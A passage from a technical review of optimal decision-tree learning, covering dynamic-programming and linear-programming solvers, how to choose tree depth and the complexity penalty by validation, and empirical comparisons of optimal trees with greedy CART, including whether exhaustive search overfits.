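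The method relies on a simple fact. Once the root split is fixed, each case goes left or right, and the best subtree for the left group does not depend on what happens in the right group. Let best(S, d) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on a group of cases S. Then

best(S, 0) = the number of cases in S outside its largest class

best(S, d) = the minimum over all splits of best(S_left, d − 1) + best(S_right, d − 1)

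where S_left and S_right are the two groups that the split produces. A penalty per split can be added inside the minimum.

To find the best depth-2 tree for the 80 cases, the algorithm tries each feature at the root. Splitting on x3 gives two groups of 40, and the best single split of each group leaves 10 errors, for a total of 20. Splitting on x1 also gives two groups of 40, but a split on x2 then classifies each group perfectly, for a total of zero errors.

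For each root split, the algorithm can search for the left and right splits separately because they are independent. For the heart-attack data at depth 2, this alone reduces the search from up to 68 billion steps to 4,085 × (4,085 + 4,085), or about 33 million. At depth 3, it reduces the number from about 2 × 10²⁵ to about 270 billion.

Subproblems also repeat. The cases with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 form the same group whichever feature the tree tests first, so the algorithm can solve for that group once and store the answer. It can label a stored answer by the tests that lead to the group or by the list of cases in it. Listing the cases takes more memory, but it also catches repeats in which different tests select the same cases.

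Bounds then eliminate much of the remaining search. Suppose the algorithm has found the error-free tree with x1 at the root and now tries x3 at the root. The left group alone has at least 10 errors, so no right subtree could make this tree as good, and the algorithm skips the right group. Another bound comes from cases with identical features but different classes, which no tree can separate. Without x2, the 80 cases would form four groups of 20 with identical features, each with 15 cases of one class and 5 of the other. A tree of any depth would then make at least 20 errors, so the algorithm could stop as soon as it found one that made 20.

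MurTree, a solver that Demirović and colleagues published in 2022, added a shortcut for the lowest two levels of the tree, where most of the computation takes place. For each class, it counts how many cases have each feature and each pair of features, then gets the remaining counts by subtraction. Of the 40 class 1 cases in the example, 20 have x1 = 1, 20 have x2 = 1 and none has both. So 20 have only x1, 20 have only x2, and 40 − 20 − 20 + 0 = 0 have neither. With the same counts for class 0, the algorithm can calculate the errors in all four leaves without sending the cases down the tree.

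STreeD, which van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović released in 2023, extends these techniques to other objectives, such as weighting some mistakes more heavily than others. Tu and Fan tested it on their 11 datasets, which range from 1,372 to 786,363 cases. With no penalty on splits, it took an average of 2.2 seconds at depth 2, 4.8 at depth 3, 134 at depth 4 and 381 at depth 5, including runs they stopped at ten minutes. With a small penalty, the average at depth 5 fell to 283 seconds, because each split then has to remove enough errors to outweigh the penalty, and the algorithm can reject more splits early.

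Running times rise steeply with depth. Van der Linden gives the worst-case work for this kind of search as proportional to n × (2F)^D, where n is the number of cases, F the number of yes-or-no features and D the depth of the tree. With 100 features, one more level multiplies the work by up to 200, while doubling the number of cases only doubles it.

### Features measured on a scale

Like the flow formulation, MurTree and STreeD accept only yes-or-no features, so analysts usually keep a few thresholds for each measurement. Tu and Fan kept at most nine per measurement, at the points that divide the cases into tenths. STreeD's certificates in their test therefore show only that a tree is the best among those that use these thresholds.

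ConTree, an algorithm by Brita and colleagues, considers all the thresholds. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same groups, so the result for one threshold can rule out others nearby. Suppose the best tree found so far makes 20 errors, and the best tree with a root split at a blood pressure of 91 makes 32. Moving the threshold past k patients changes the group of only those k patients, so if the subtrees stay the same, the number of errors changes by at most k. The best tree at the new threshold must therefore make at least 32 − k errors, because otherwise its subtrees would make fewer than 32 errors with the root split at 91. A tree with fewer than 20 errors is possible only if the threshold moves past at least 13 patients, so ConTree can skip all closer thresholds.

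Earlier solvers used the same bound but found k by comparing two groups case by case. ConTree sorts the patients by blood pressure in advance, so k is the difference between two positions in the list. At depth 2, its three pruning rules based on this idea together removed more than 99.6% of the root splits it would otherwise have examined.

On the 16 datasets that OCT failed to solve in four hours, ConTree found the best depth-2 tree and proved it optimal in 0.3 seconds or less. It also solved all 16 at depth 3, in at most 136 seconds. Within four hours it solved 12 of them at depth 4, 8 at depth 5 and 7 at depth 6. The number of features often affected the running time more than the number of cases did. A dataset with 196,045 cases and 3 features took 211 seconds at depth 4, while one with 1,552 cases and 27 features took almost three and a half hours.

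ConTree can also be set to stop once it has proved that a tree's training accuracy is within one percentage point of the best possible. With this setting, it finishes at depth 4 on 15 of the 16 datasets. One of these, with 14,318 cases, took 191 seconds, although four hours had not been enough for a full proof of optimality. Local search and stalled OCT runs usually can't provide such a guarantee.

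Considering all the thresholds seems to improve predictions only modestly. Brita and colleagues found that, at depth 3, ConTree's trees were 0.7% more accurate on new cases than optimal trees trained on coarsely binned data.

### Linear programming without branching

The newest mathematical programming methods use many ideas from dynamic programming. Tu and Fan's formulation has an exact relaxation, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

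At depth 3, a full tree has four splits on its lowest level. The formulation creates a group for each of them, containing that split, its two leaves and the two splits above it. An option for a group specifies what happens at every node in it. The option's score is the number of cases in the data that it misclassifies in those leaves, plus a share of any penalties. The model picks one option per group, and the chosen options must match on any splits their groups share. Tu and Fan prove that any fractional solution is a weighted average of real trees, so fractional values can't hide errors as they do in OCT. An average can't score lower than the lowest-scoring tree in it, so the relaxation's minimum is the score of the best tree.

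The model has no variables for individual cases, so its size depends on the number of features and the depth of the tree, not directly on the number of cases. With 100 yes-or-no features, a tree of depth 3 requires four million options. Tu and Fan reduce these to 20,000 by keeping only the best of the options that affect the rest of the tree in the same way and by merging groups. They find the best option by solving small subtree problems with the same recursion as dynamic programming.

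For deeper trees, even the reduced model is too large to write out in full, so their fastest method, JT-CG, starts with a few options and adds others only if they might improve the tree. The table shows how many of 22 trees each method certified within ten minutes at each depth, with one tree per problem (11 datasets, each with and without a penalty on splits).

| Method | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
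|---|---|---|---|---|
| BendersOCT | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MurTree | 22 | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| STreeD | 22 | 22 | 21 | 12 |
| JT-CG | 22 | 22 | 22 | 19 |

On the 77 problems that both STreeD and JT-CG solved, JT-CG was typically about 22 times faster. Some of this speedup may be due to hardware, because JT-CG ran on a graphics processor for most of the deeper problems. A related method by Tu and Fan, which combines the subtree costs directly, certified 41 of the 44 problems at depths 4 and 5 when it could use the graphics processor. In a separate test on eight processor cores without the graphics processor, it certified 29, fewer than STreeD's 33.

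Hu, Chen and Allen (2026), in *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, combine the same techniques in a way that resembles local search. Their program starts from CART's tree and repeatedly replaces a subtree with a better one, which it finds by dynamic programming while the rest of the tree stays fixed. If an exact search of the whole tree finds no improvement, the tree is optimal among those that use the thresholds considered. On some of their 27 datasets, the program proved this sooner than a warm-started integer-programming solver did. However, it considers only some of the possible thresholds to save time, and Hu and colleagues show that this can exclude the best tree.

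### What remains out of reach

At depths 2 and 3, exact solutions are now routine, even for hundreds of thousands of cases, as long as each measurement has only a few candidate thresholds. Depth 4 is usually feasible. At depth 5, success depends on the data. JT-CG failed three times at this depth, twice on a dataset with 101,766 cases and 315 yes-or-no features (once with the penalty and once without) and once on the dataset with 786,363 cases and 131 features (without the penalty). Tuning a tree requires solving the problem many times, so if one run takes ten minutes, tuning can take hours.

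Hyperplane splits are harder to handle because dynamic programming has to go through the candidate splits, and the number of ways to divide n cases with a hyperplane grows roughly as n to the power of the number of features. For OCT-H, the practical options are still a mixed-integer solver, which rarely finishes, and local search, which can't prove that its tree is optimal. Dynamic programming also gets slower when the objective isn't a sum over the leaves. With the F1-score, for instance, the best left subtree depends on the mistakes in the right one, so the algorithm has to keep several candidates for each group of cases.

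## Choosing the depth and the number of splits by validation

An optimal tree never makes more training errors when it is allowed more splits, so analysts choose its size using validation data. They usually cap the depth first, then use the validation data to decide how much of that depth the tree uses.

The cap on depth limits computing time, overfitting and the effort of reading the tree, and each may call for a different value. Running times rise so steeply with depth that a tree of a depth the data would support may take too long to compute. Overfitting depends more on the number of cases. A full tree of depth 5 would divide the 215 heart-attack patients among 32 leaves, an average of fewer than seven per leaf, while a full tree of depth 3 would average about 27. A doctor who applies a tree of depth 10 to one patient answers at most ten questions, but reading the whole tree may involve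 as many as 1,024 leaves.

If the deepest trees allowed perform best on the validation data, a still deeper tree might have predicted better. This matters when the analyst capped the depth to limit training time, but not when the cap was meant to keep the tree readable, because the analyst then wanted the best tree of that depth anyway.

### The 2017 procedure

The complexity parameter α is awkward to tune directly because it can take any value from zero up. A grid of values might produce one tree ten times and miss another altogether. The number of splits is always whole, so Bertsimas and Dunn tuned that first and converted the result to α afterwards. They removed the penalty from the objective and added a limit C on the number of splits:

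sum of d_t over all branch nodes ≤ C

The analyst fixes the cap on depth and the smallest permitted leaf, and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each depth D up to the cap, and each C from 1 to 2^D − 1, choose a starting tree. The candidates are CART's tree, cut back to depth D and C splits, and all trees from earlier problems that respect both limits. The one with the fewest training errors becomes the warm start.
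2. Solve the problem from that start and add the solution to the pool of candidates.
3. After the last problem, drop every tree that no value of α would select.
4. Score the remaining trees on the validation data and pick the best.
5. Find the interval of α for which this tree has the lowest cost, and take its midpoint.
6. Train a new tree with this α on the training and validation data together.

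A depth cap of 4 requires solving 1 + 3 + 7 + 15 = 26 problems, and raising it to 5 adds another 31. At half an hour each, the 26 problems take 13 hours. Six of them repeat earlier problems, because a tree with C splits can't be deeper than C. For example, the best tree with one split is the same for depth caps of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The analyst can skip a repeated problem if the solver has already proved the earlier answer optimal.

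If the analyst starts with small limits on depth and the number of splits and then raises either one, every earlier tree remains available. The number of training errors therefore can't rise, even if the solver runs out of time before finding a better tree.

Because α penalizes the number of splits but not depth, only the tree with the fewest errors for each number of splits can reach the validation stage, apart from ties. With a maximum depth of 4, a tree has at most 15 splits, so no more than 16 trees are validated, including the one with no splits.

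### The α intervals for the 80 cases

Suppose a dataset of 160 cases is split into the 80 training cases from the earlier example, 40 for validation and 40 for testing. The baseline is 40 errors, and the maximum depth is 2.

| Splits | Training errors | Cost | α for which the cost is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | above 1/2 |
| 1 | 20 | 1/2 + α | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1/2 + 2α | none |
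| 3 | 0 | 3α | below 1/4 |

The boundaries are the values of α at which two neighbouring trees have equal costs. Setting 3α = 1/2 + α gives α = 1/4, and setting 1/2 + α = 1 gives α = 1/2. In general, the boundary between two neighbouring trees is the difference in their errors, as a share of the baseline, divided by the difference in their numbers of splits.

A tree with two splits is never optimal. After a split on x1, a split on x2 classifies one group of 40 perfectly but leaves 20 errors in the other. A tree with a single split on x3 also makes 20 errors, and its penalty is smaller by α.

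Even a two-split tree with 15 errors would not have the lowest cost for any α. Its cost would be 3/8 + 2α, which is below the cost of one split only if α is less than 1/8, and below the cost of three splits only if α is more than 3/8. It would need fewer than 10 errors, the halfway point between 20 and 0, to have the lowest cost for some α. The third step can therefore discard the best tree of a given size before it is scored on the validation data. Tuning the number of splits directly avoids this.

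If the three-split tree does best on the validation data, α is set to 1/8, the midpoint of that tree's interval from 0 to 1/4. If the one-split tree does best, α is 3/8. The midpoint is a sensible choice because the boundaries will shift a little with the larger final training set, and the midpoint is as far as possible from both. Dividing the errors by the baseline also helps keep the boundaries in place. If the 40 validation cases have the same proportions as the first 80, the combined baseline is 60 and the boundaries stay at 1/4 and 1/2. With a penalty in raw errors, the lower boundary would move from 10 errors per split to 15.

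A value of α chosen for one program can't be reused in another that scales the errors differently. CART's formula puts the lower boundary for these cases at 1/8, because it divides the errors by all 80 cases instead of by the baseline of 40.

The intervals can also be wrong if the solver returns trees that are not optimal. Suppose it ran out of time on the three-split problem and returned a tree with 20 errors. The single split would then seem best for every α below 1/2, an interval with midpoint 1/4. At α = 1/4, the single split and the optimal three-split tree have the same objective value, so the final run could return either one. Most of the 2017 runs ended without a certificate of optimality, so some of their intervals may have been wrong for this reason.

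### From one division to cross-validation

Bertsimas and Dunn used 50% of each dataset for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing. They repeated the process for five random divisions and averaged the test results. Averaging makes the reported accuracy steadier, but in each repetition they still chose the tree using a single quarter of the data. For the Wine dataset, which has 178 cases, a quarter is about 45, so one extra mistake lowers the validation accuracy by more than two percentage points, and two trees of different sizes can easily differ by that much by chance.

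Later applications commonly use k-fold cross-validation to choose the depth, which means solving each problem k times. This was hardly practical when one problem could take two hours to solve, but local search made it feasible.

The MIT group's later software also sets α automatically. *Optimal Survival Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2020), which extends the method to predicting the time until an event such as death, explains that the program generates many trees during training and combines their results to do this. The analyst still has to choose the depth, which Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues did by five-fold cross-validation.

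Their experiment used 1,000 datasets simulated from random trees of depth 3 or 4, so they knew the true tree for each dataset. They tried depths up to three levels greater than the true one. With few training cases, cross-validation selected small trees. With more cases it selected larger ones, and in the larger samples they had about as many nodes as the true trees.

The small trees often put cases from different true leaves into the same leaf. Bertsimas and colleagues compared the leaves of each fitted tree with those of the true tree. With 100 training cases, most of them observed until the event, only 37% of the cases in a typical case's fitted leaf came from the same true leaf. With 10,000 cases, this rose to 87%. The trees rarely separated cases that belonged together. Of the cases in a typical case's true leaf, 93% were in the same fitted leaf with 100 training cases and 91% with 10,000.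 On a small sample, cross-validation may choose a tree well below the true size because there is too little evidence to place the remaining splits reliably, so a shallow tree chosen from 100 cases is weak evidence that the underlying pattern is simple.

Some users of the software set α to zero. *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) does this and limits the depth and the number of features per split directly, to show how accuracy changes with each limit. The comparison is clear, but with α at zero, useless splits aren't penalized. On the 80 cases at depth 3, the error-free tree with four leaves would tie with error-free trees that have up to eight.

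### A grid of depths from 4 to 10

In *Child Care Provider Survival Analysis*, Sherlock, Knopf and colleagues (2022) chose depth partly for readability. They used the group's software to predict how long 5,540 child care providers in Florida would stay in business. They tried every depth cap from 4 to 10, let the program tune α, and required at least 75 providers in each leaf. They divided the providers once, with 75% for training and 25% held out, instead of using cross-validation.

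The measure of fit was Harrell's C, the share of pairs of providers for which the model correctly predicts which closes first, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Depth cap | α | C on training data | C on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000844 | 0.849 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.000905 | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| 6 | 0.000293 | 0.872 | 0.883 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.00000158 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
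| 9 and 10 | 0.000172 | 0.880 | 0.891 |

The held-out score was highest at depths 9 and 10, but Sherlock and colleagues chose a depth of 5. Increasing the depth from 4 to 5 raised the score by 0.017, the largest gain, and going on to 9 would have added only 0.011. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, while a tree of depth 9 could have had about 55, because the training data had only enough providers to put 75 in each of that many leaves.

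The held-out scores show no overfitting even at depth 10, perhaps because the minimum leaf size had already prevented it. The reason to choose depth 5 is therefore readability. Validation can measure how much accuracy the simpler tree loses, here about one pair in a hundred, but it can't determine whether the gain in readability is worth that loss.

Sherlock and colleagues then trained the depth-5 tree again with a different random seed, which changed both the starting trees and the division of the data. The new tree used the same variables, and C was 0.87 on both the training and the held-out data. Repeating the fit is an easy way to check that the chosen tree doesn't depend on one favorable division, though two runs give little information about how often the splits would change.

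### Five ways to control size

Depth is one of several settings an analyst can tune. Van der Linden and colleagues compared five of them on their 109 datasets, using STreeD with a depth cap of 5. For each, they used five-fold cross-validation to choose among up to ten values.

| Setting tuned | Values tried | Size of the chosen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 to 5 | larger |
| Minimum leaf size | from one case to the number of cases outside the largest class | larger |
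| Number of splits | 0 to 31 | smaller |
| Charge per leaf | 0 to 5% of the number of cases | smaller |
| Smoothing | 0 to 5% of the number of cases | smaller |

Smoothing calculates the error as if each leaf contained x extra cases of every class. With two classes, a leaf with n cases and m errors counts as n(m + x) ÷ (n + 2x) errors. If x is 1, a pure leaf of 20 cases counts as 0.91 errors, while two pure leaves of 10 count as 1.67 together. Smoothing therefore penalizes needless splits, although the formula has no explicit penalty for size.

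All five methods reached about the same accuracy on new cases, with no statistically significant differences, and all did better than no tuning. Varying any of the settings produces a series of trees from small to large, and cross-validation can probably find a suitable tree in each series. The results suggest that the α intervals in the 2017 procedure aren't needed for accuracy, since tuning the number of splits directly worked about as well as tuning a penalty on size, but the experiment did not test the interval method itself.

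The methods differed more in speed and tree size. Tuning depth was by far the fastest because it has only six values to try, and five of them are shallower than the cap. With 50 yes-or-no features, the worst-case work at depth 4 is a hundredth of the work at depth 5, so trying every depth takes little longer than solving the deepest problem once. The other methods may have to solve a depth-5 problem for each of their ten values.

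Tuning depth is faster but gives larger trees. If one part of the data needs a path of four tests, a depth limit of 4 also lets every other branch grow to four tests. Limiting the total number of splits, or penalizing each one, favours the splits that reduce error most, wherever they are in the tree. In another test at depth 4, van der Linden and colleagues found that tuning the number of splits, the penalty or the smoothing gave significantly smaller trees than tuning depth or minimum leaf size. Trying 20 values instead of 10 roughly doubled the running time and usually made the trees even smaller, but no more accurate.

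If people will read the tree, it makes sense to cap the depth and tune the number of splits or α within that cap. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend tuning depth alone mainly for large datasets, where running time matters more and tuning improves accuracy less.

A badly chosen range can undo the benefit of tuning. Van der Linden and colleagues criticise an earlier study of GOSDT, another solver for optimal trees, for trying to limit trees to n leaves by adding 1/n to the error rate for each leaf. With n = 8, the total for a perfect tree with eight leaves is 8 × 1/8 = 1. With two classes, a single leaf misclassifies at most half the cases, so its total is at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Because the solver minimises this total, it would always choose the single leaf over the perfect tree.

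Which setting is tuned matters more for CART. Van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees grown without a tight depth limit were significantly less accurate when depth was tuned instead of α. They also tried choosing the largest α whose validation error was close to the lowest, a common way to favour smaller trees. This greatly reduced the number of leaves but lowered accuracy on data where overfitting had not been a problem.

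### The winning score is not a test score

The highest cross-validation score among the depths tried is usually higher than the accuracy to expect on new cases. Suppose trees of five different depths all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each cross-validation score has a standard error of two percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest of the five would average about 82.3%. In practice, the scores tend to rise and fall together because they are computed from the same cases. This makes the bias smaller, but it still grows with the number of settings tried.

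Five-fold cross-validation also has a smaller bias in the other direction. Each trial tree learns from 80% of the training data, so it may predict slightly worse than the final tree, which learns from all of it. The two biases may not cancel out.

To keep test cases out of the tuning, van der Linden and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and used each part once for testing. In each round, they tuned the tree by five-fold cross-validation on the other four parts, then scored the final tree on the test part. With ten settings, each round requires 50 trial trees and one final tree, so each tuning method requires 255 trees per dataset. The five rounds may select trees of different sizes, so the average test score measures the performance of the whole procedure rather than that of any single tree.

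In the Florida study, Sherlock and colleagues call their held-out quarter test data, but they looked at its scores before settling on depth 5, so it also served as validation data. Using a second random seed doesn't solve this, because the new held-out quarter came from the same providers that had informed the choice of depth. The resulting bias is probably small, since they compared only seven depths and did not choose the one with the highest score. An independent estimate would still have required a third group of providers that was not used in the comparison. A separate test group is also needed when a tree imitates another model and the analyst tunes it on fidelity, the share of cases on which the two agree.

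## Whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones

Bertsimas and Dunn first compared OCT with CART on simulated data. They generated random trees, used each to assign classes to random cases, and trained both methods on those cases. The two methods predicted new cases about equally well, but OCT's trees were closer in shape to the trees that generated the data. A tree can predict well without having the right structure, like the greedy tree in the 80-case example, which had eight leaves and made no errors.

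Every simulated dataset came from a small tree of the kind that OCT looks for. This result therefore does not refute the old worry that optimal trees overfit, although Bertsimas and Dunn thought it did.

They then used 53 real datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. With the depth limit at 4, the mean accuracies on new cases were as follows.

| Method | Depth limit | Mean accuracy |
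|---|---|---|
| CART | 4 | 79.8% |
| OCT | 4 | 80.4% |
| OCT-H | 4 | 82.9% |
| CART | none | 80.7% |
| Random forest | not applicable | 85.8% |

(A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and predicts the class that most of them choose.)

Bertsimas and Dunn summarised the gains over CART as 1 to 2 percentage points for OCT and 3 to 5 for OCT-H. At depth 4, OCT's gain was only 0.6 points. The solver was least likely to finish at that depth, so these trees may have been further from optimal than the shallower ones. These gains are means, and results varied considerably between datasets. OCT and CART tied on many, and CART won on some.

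CART without a depth limit scored slightly higher than OCT. OCT-H scored higher than both, but it also uses a richer kind of split, so we can't tell from its lead how much choosing all the splits together helps. The random forest scored almost three points higher than OCT-H.

### CART with and without a depth limit

Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Non-Greedy Algorithms for Decision Tree Optimization*. They compared old and new methods on 20 classification datasets and found that only one of the new ones improved significantly on CART. They let CART grow to a depth of 30 in one program and without a limit in another, then pruned the trees by cross-validation. They could not find a program for OCT, so they copied its depth-4 accuracies from the 2017 paper, which covered 13 of their datasets.

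CART with the limit of 30 scored higher than OCT on 10 of the 13 datasets. Six of the 13 show the range of results.

| Dataset | Classes | Average depth of CART's tree | CART accuracy | OCT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 11.7 | 84.3% | 54.7% |
| Car evaluation | 4 | 11.8 | 96.4% | 78.8% |
| Satellite images | 6 | 11.8 | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Banknotes | 2 | 5.8 | 97.9% | 90.7% |
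| Wine | 3 | 3.0 | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Blood donation | 2 | 0 | 75.2% | 77.0% |

CART's trees for the digits averaged 107 leaves, while a tree of depth 4 can have at most 16. CART predicted better on all nine datasets where its trees averaged more than four levels, and OCT predicted better on three of the other four. Depth is therefore the most likely reason for the gap, though the two sets of figures also come from different random divisions of the data, and CART usually had slightly more training data.

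GOSDT, the one optimal-tree program that Zharmagambetov and colleagues could run, finished within their time limit on only five datasets. It was too slow to tune, so they kept its default penalty, under which an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by five percentage points. On the car data, GOSDT returned a tree with no splits, which was 68.7% accurate. That tree may well be optimal under such a heavy penalty, so its poor score counts more against the penalty than against optimal search.

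The exception to their verdict was tree alternating optimization (TAO), which one of the paper's four authors had helped develop. TAO resembles Dunn's local search, but for trees with one feature per split it starts from CART's tree instead of a random one. It had the highest test accuracy on 18 of the 20 datasets. Across all 20, its trees were on average 1.6 points more accurate than the CART trees they started from, and they were never larger. So even this study contains evidence that revising splits together improves on greedy growth when size is held constant.

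Depth does not explain TAO's advantage with hyperplane splits. TAO beat OCT-H on 12 of the 13 datasets, and on six of the 13 its hyperplane trees averaged no more than four levels. It won on five of those six, with 81.2% against 71.0% on a German credit dataset and 93.3% against 86.6% on spam email. Either many of the 2017 OCT-H trees were far from optimal, which is plausible given how few runs finished, or TAO's way of fitting the weights generalises better.

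Zharmagambetov and colleagues also argued that few real problems fit into a tree of depth 4. One of their datasets has 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet, and a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it can't predict them all. The argument is weaker for problems with two classes. In an earlier version of their study, with 180 two-class datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that tuned optimal trees usually stayed well within a depth limit of 5.

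Other disagreements in the literature have similar causes. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons and found that papers proposing a new optimal method usually gave CART the same depth limit, while papers by other researchers usually didn't. Siegfried Nijssen and Elisa Fromont tested an early optimal method, DL8, under both kinds of comparison. When DL8 and a greedy program had the same coarsened data and the same minimum leaf size, DL8 was significantly better on 9 of 20 datasets and worse on one. When the greedy program had the original measurements and no minimum leaf size, it did better than DL8 on most of the datasets. In a 2024 comparison by Marton and colleagues, DL8's successor came second to last, but it was fixed at depth 4 without tuning, while most of the competing methods had tuned settings and grew to depths of 7 to 10.

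Even under the same depth limit, optimal trees may not beat greedy ones on every dataset. Olde (2022), a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, compared the methods on 17 datasets at depths 1 to 3 and found that optimal trees did not consistently beat CART. If the true average gain is about one percentage point, 17 datasets could easily give mixed results.

### The comparison on 109 datasets

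The most thorough test so far, in the final version of the study by van der Linden and colleagues (2026), covers 109 two-class datasets from OpenML, another public repository, with five runs on each. The study used STreeD, which proves its trees optimal, so unfinished searches could not affect the result as they did in 2017. The optimal and greedy methods received the same yes-or-no features, made by cutting each measurement at up to ten thresholds, and cross-validation set the size of every tree.

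With equal depth limits, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5, close to the original claim of 1 to 2 points. To test whether chance could explain these differences, van der Linden and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and compared the average ranks, so that one dataset with a huge difference could not dominate the result. The optimal trees' advantage was statistically significant at all three depths.

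Without a depth limit, CART had the highest average accuracy, slightly above that of the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were about five times as large.

Two further checks gave weaker results. In one, van der Linden and colleagues kept the original measurements and used ConTree, which considers every threshold. The gains were about the same as before, 1.2 points at depth 3 and 1.4 at depth 4, but they were no longer significant in the rank test. This check covered fewer datasets because ConTree did not finish within 24 hours on 17 of the 109.

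The other check used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Optimal trees were significantly better at depth 3. At depth 4 they led by 0.8 points, which was not significant. At depth 5 they led by 0.9 points on average, but CART had the better average rank, because it was a few points ahead on more of the datasets while the optimal trees were far ahead on a few. Someone with a single dataset that has a rare class might reasonably try both.

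The choice of datasets also limits the conclusions. All 109 have two classes, and for the earlier version van der Linden and colleagues kept only datasets with at most 50 features, at most eight of them numeric, so that the optimal method could handle them. This excludes problems like classifying the ten handwritten digits, where deep greedy trees had their largest lead.

### Why impurity harms an optimal tree

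Greedy methods need an impurity measure because they score each split on its own. An optimal method evaluates a split together with everything below it, so an impurity measure doesn't help.

Suppose again that there are 80 cases, 40 in each class, but that the tree can have only one split. One candidate produces groups of 30 against 10 and 10 against 30, for 20 errors. Another produces a pure group of 18 and a group of 22 against 40, for 22 errors. The average Gini impurity is 0.375 for the first candidate and 0.355 for the second, so a program that minimises impurity picks the second. This may be sensible if more splits are to follow, but if the tree ends there, it makes two more errors than it would have made with the first.

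The same thing happens at the bottom of a larger tree. To use impurity as an objective for the whole tree, van der Linden and colleagues multiply each leaf's impurity by its number of cases and add up the results. A leaf with eight cases and two errors then contributes 3 to the total. Splitting it into a pure leaf of four and another leaf with two cases of each class reduces that contribution to 2, although there are still two errors and the second leaf now predicts no better than chance. Entropy favors purity even more strongly, and rates that pair of leaves, with two errors, as better than a single leaf of eight with only one error.

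This fits the finding mentioned earlier that greedy trees do better when trained on impurity and optimal trees do better when trained on error. On the 180 datasets of the earlier version, greedy trees of depth up to 4 were 1.2% more accurate on new cases when trained on Gini impurity instead of error. For optimal trees, every curved measure van der Linden and colleagues tried did significantly worse than error, and Gini impurity lowered accuracy by up to 2% on simulated data with noisy features. A study that trains both kinds of tree on Gini impurity therefore puts the optimal ones at a disadvantage.

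When data are scarce, other objectives can work better than counting raw errors. In simulations with 50 training cases and noisy features, two alternatives raised accuracy by about 1%. One is the smoothed error from the previous section, with one imaginary case of each class added to every leaf. The other replaces a leaf's observed error rate with a pessimistic estimate, which is higher for small leaves. Both penalize tiny leaves, even pure ones. With 100 or more training cases, their advantage disappeared.

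Optimal methods can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others without a new measure of impurity. Researchers have proposed many splitting rules that account for these weights in greedy trees, but van der Linden and colleagues note that none has proved clearly better than the rest.

### Does a thorough search overfit?

Thomas Dietterich made the classic case against optimal trees in 1995, drawing on experiments by Quinlan and Cameron-Jones. The argument has four steps:

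1. An exhaustive search considers far more trees than a greedy one.
2. The more trees a program considers, the more likely it is that some of them fit accidental patterns in the training data.
3. The program selects the tree with the best training score, so it may prefer an accidental pattern to a real one.
4. An optimal tree will therefore tend to predict new cases worse than a greedy tree, and analysts should grow trees greedily with a penalty for size.

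The first two steps are correct. Suppose a coin flip decides the class of each of 20 cases. A rule chosen in advance has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. A program that tries ten unrelated rules has about a 6% chance of finding one that does this well, and a program that tries 1,000 is almost certain to.

The third step is also possible, but it applies to greedy programs too. On the heart-attack data, CART picks its first split from up to 4,085 candidates, and it can pick one that fits the training data well only by chance. An optimal search runs a greater risk of this, but the difference is only one of degree.

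The fourth step does not follow, because overfitting depends on the size of the tree as well as on the number of trees the search considers. An optimal tree with eight leaves fits the training data at least as closely as a greedy tree with eight leaves, so the same limit restricts the greedy method more. An analyst who tunes each method separately can offset the wider search by giving the optimal tree fewer leaves. Dietterich recommended combining greedy growth with a penalty for size, but the penalty can also be used with an optimal search.

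Van der Linden and colleagues tested this on three large real datasets by training trees of depth 3 on samples of increasing size. Without tuning, the optimal trees overfitted the small samples and predicted new cases worse than CART trees with the same depth limit, so Dietterich was right about this case. With tuning, the optimal trees consistently predicted better than the CART trees. Tuning mattered less as the samples grew, because fewer accidental patterns were strong enough to determine which tree was chosen.

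In simulations based on true trees, van der Linden and colleagues added random errors to the features or flipped the classes of some training cases. As either kind of noise increased, tuned optimal trees predicted better than CART with or without a depth limit. Noise might have been expected to favour the greedy method, since it creates more accidental patterns. When many classes were wrong, CART without a depth limit grew much larger trees and became less accurate than both the optimal trees and depth-limited CART.

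Some later criticism has the same weakness as the original argument. Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun reported in 2024 that one optimal method tends to overfit and another to underfit, and that their own Bayesian method, MAPTree, does neither. However, they averaged each method's results over all its settings instead of choosing the best setting for each dataset. Their results therefore show that optimal trees can overfit or underfit with bad settings, but not that they do so after tuning. MAPTree also ran without a depth limit, while its competitors had one.

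In *Rolling Lookahead Learning for Optimal Classification Trees* (2023), Organ, Kayış and Khaniyev propose a compromise between greedy and optimal training. They cite earlier work on "learning pathology", the idea that looking too many splits ahead can make predictions worse. Their program finds the best tree of depth 2, keeps only its root split, and repeats this in each of the two resulting groups. In 808 of 1,330 tests (61%), it predicted new cases better than both the greedy and the optimal methods they compared it with.

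This is the strongest evidence for the objection, but the two-step method may have won some comparisons because the trees it beat were not optimal. On one dataset with about 50,000 cases, the optimal benchmark BendersOCT still had an optimality gap of 100% after 30 minutes, while the two-step method finished its depth-2 problem in under two minutes. If other benchmark runs also stalled, some of the wins were against trees that were not optimal. Showing that looking further ahead makes predictions worse would require a comparison with tuned trees that are proven optimal.

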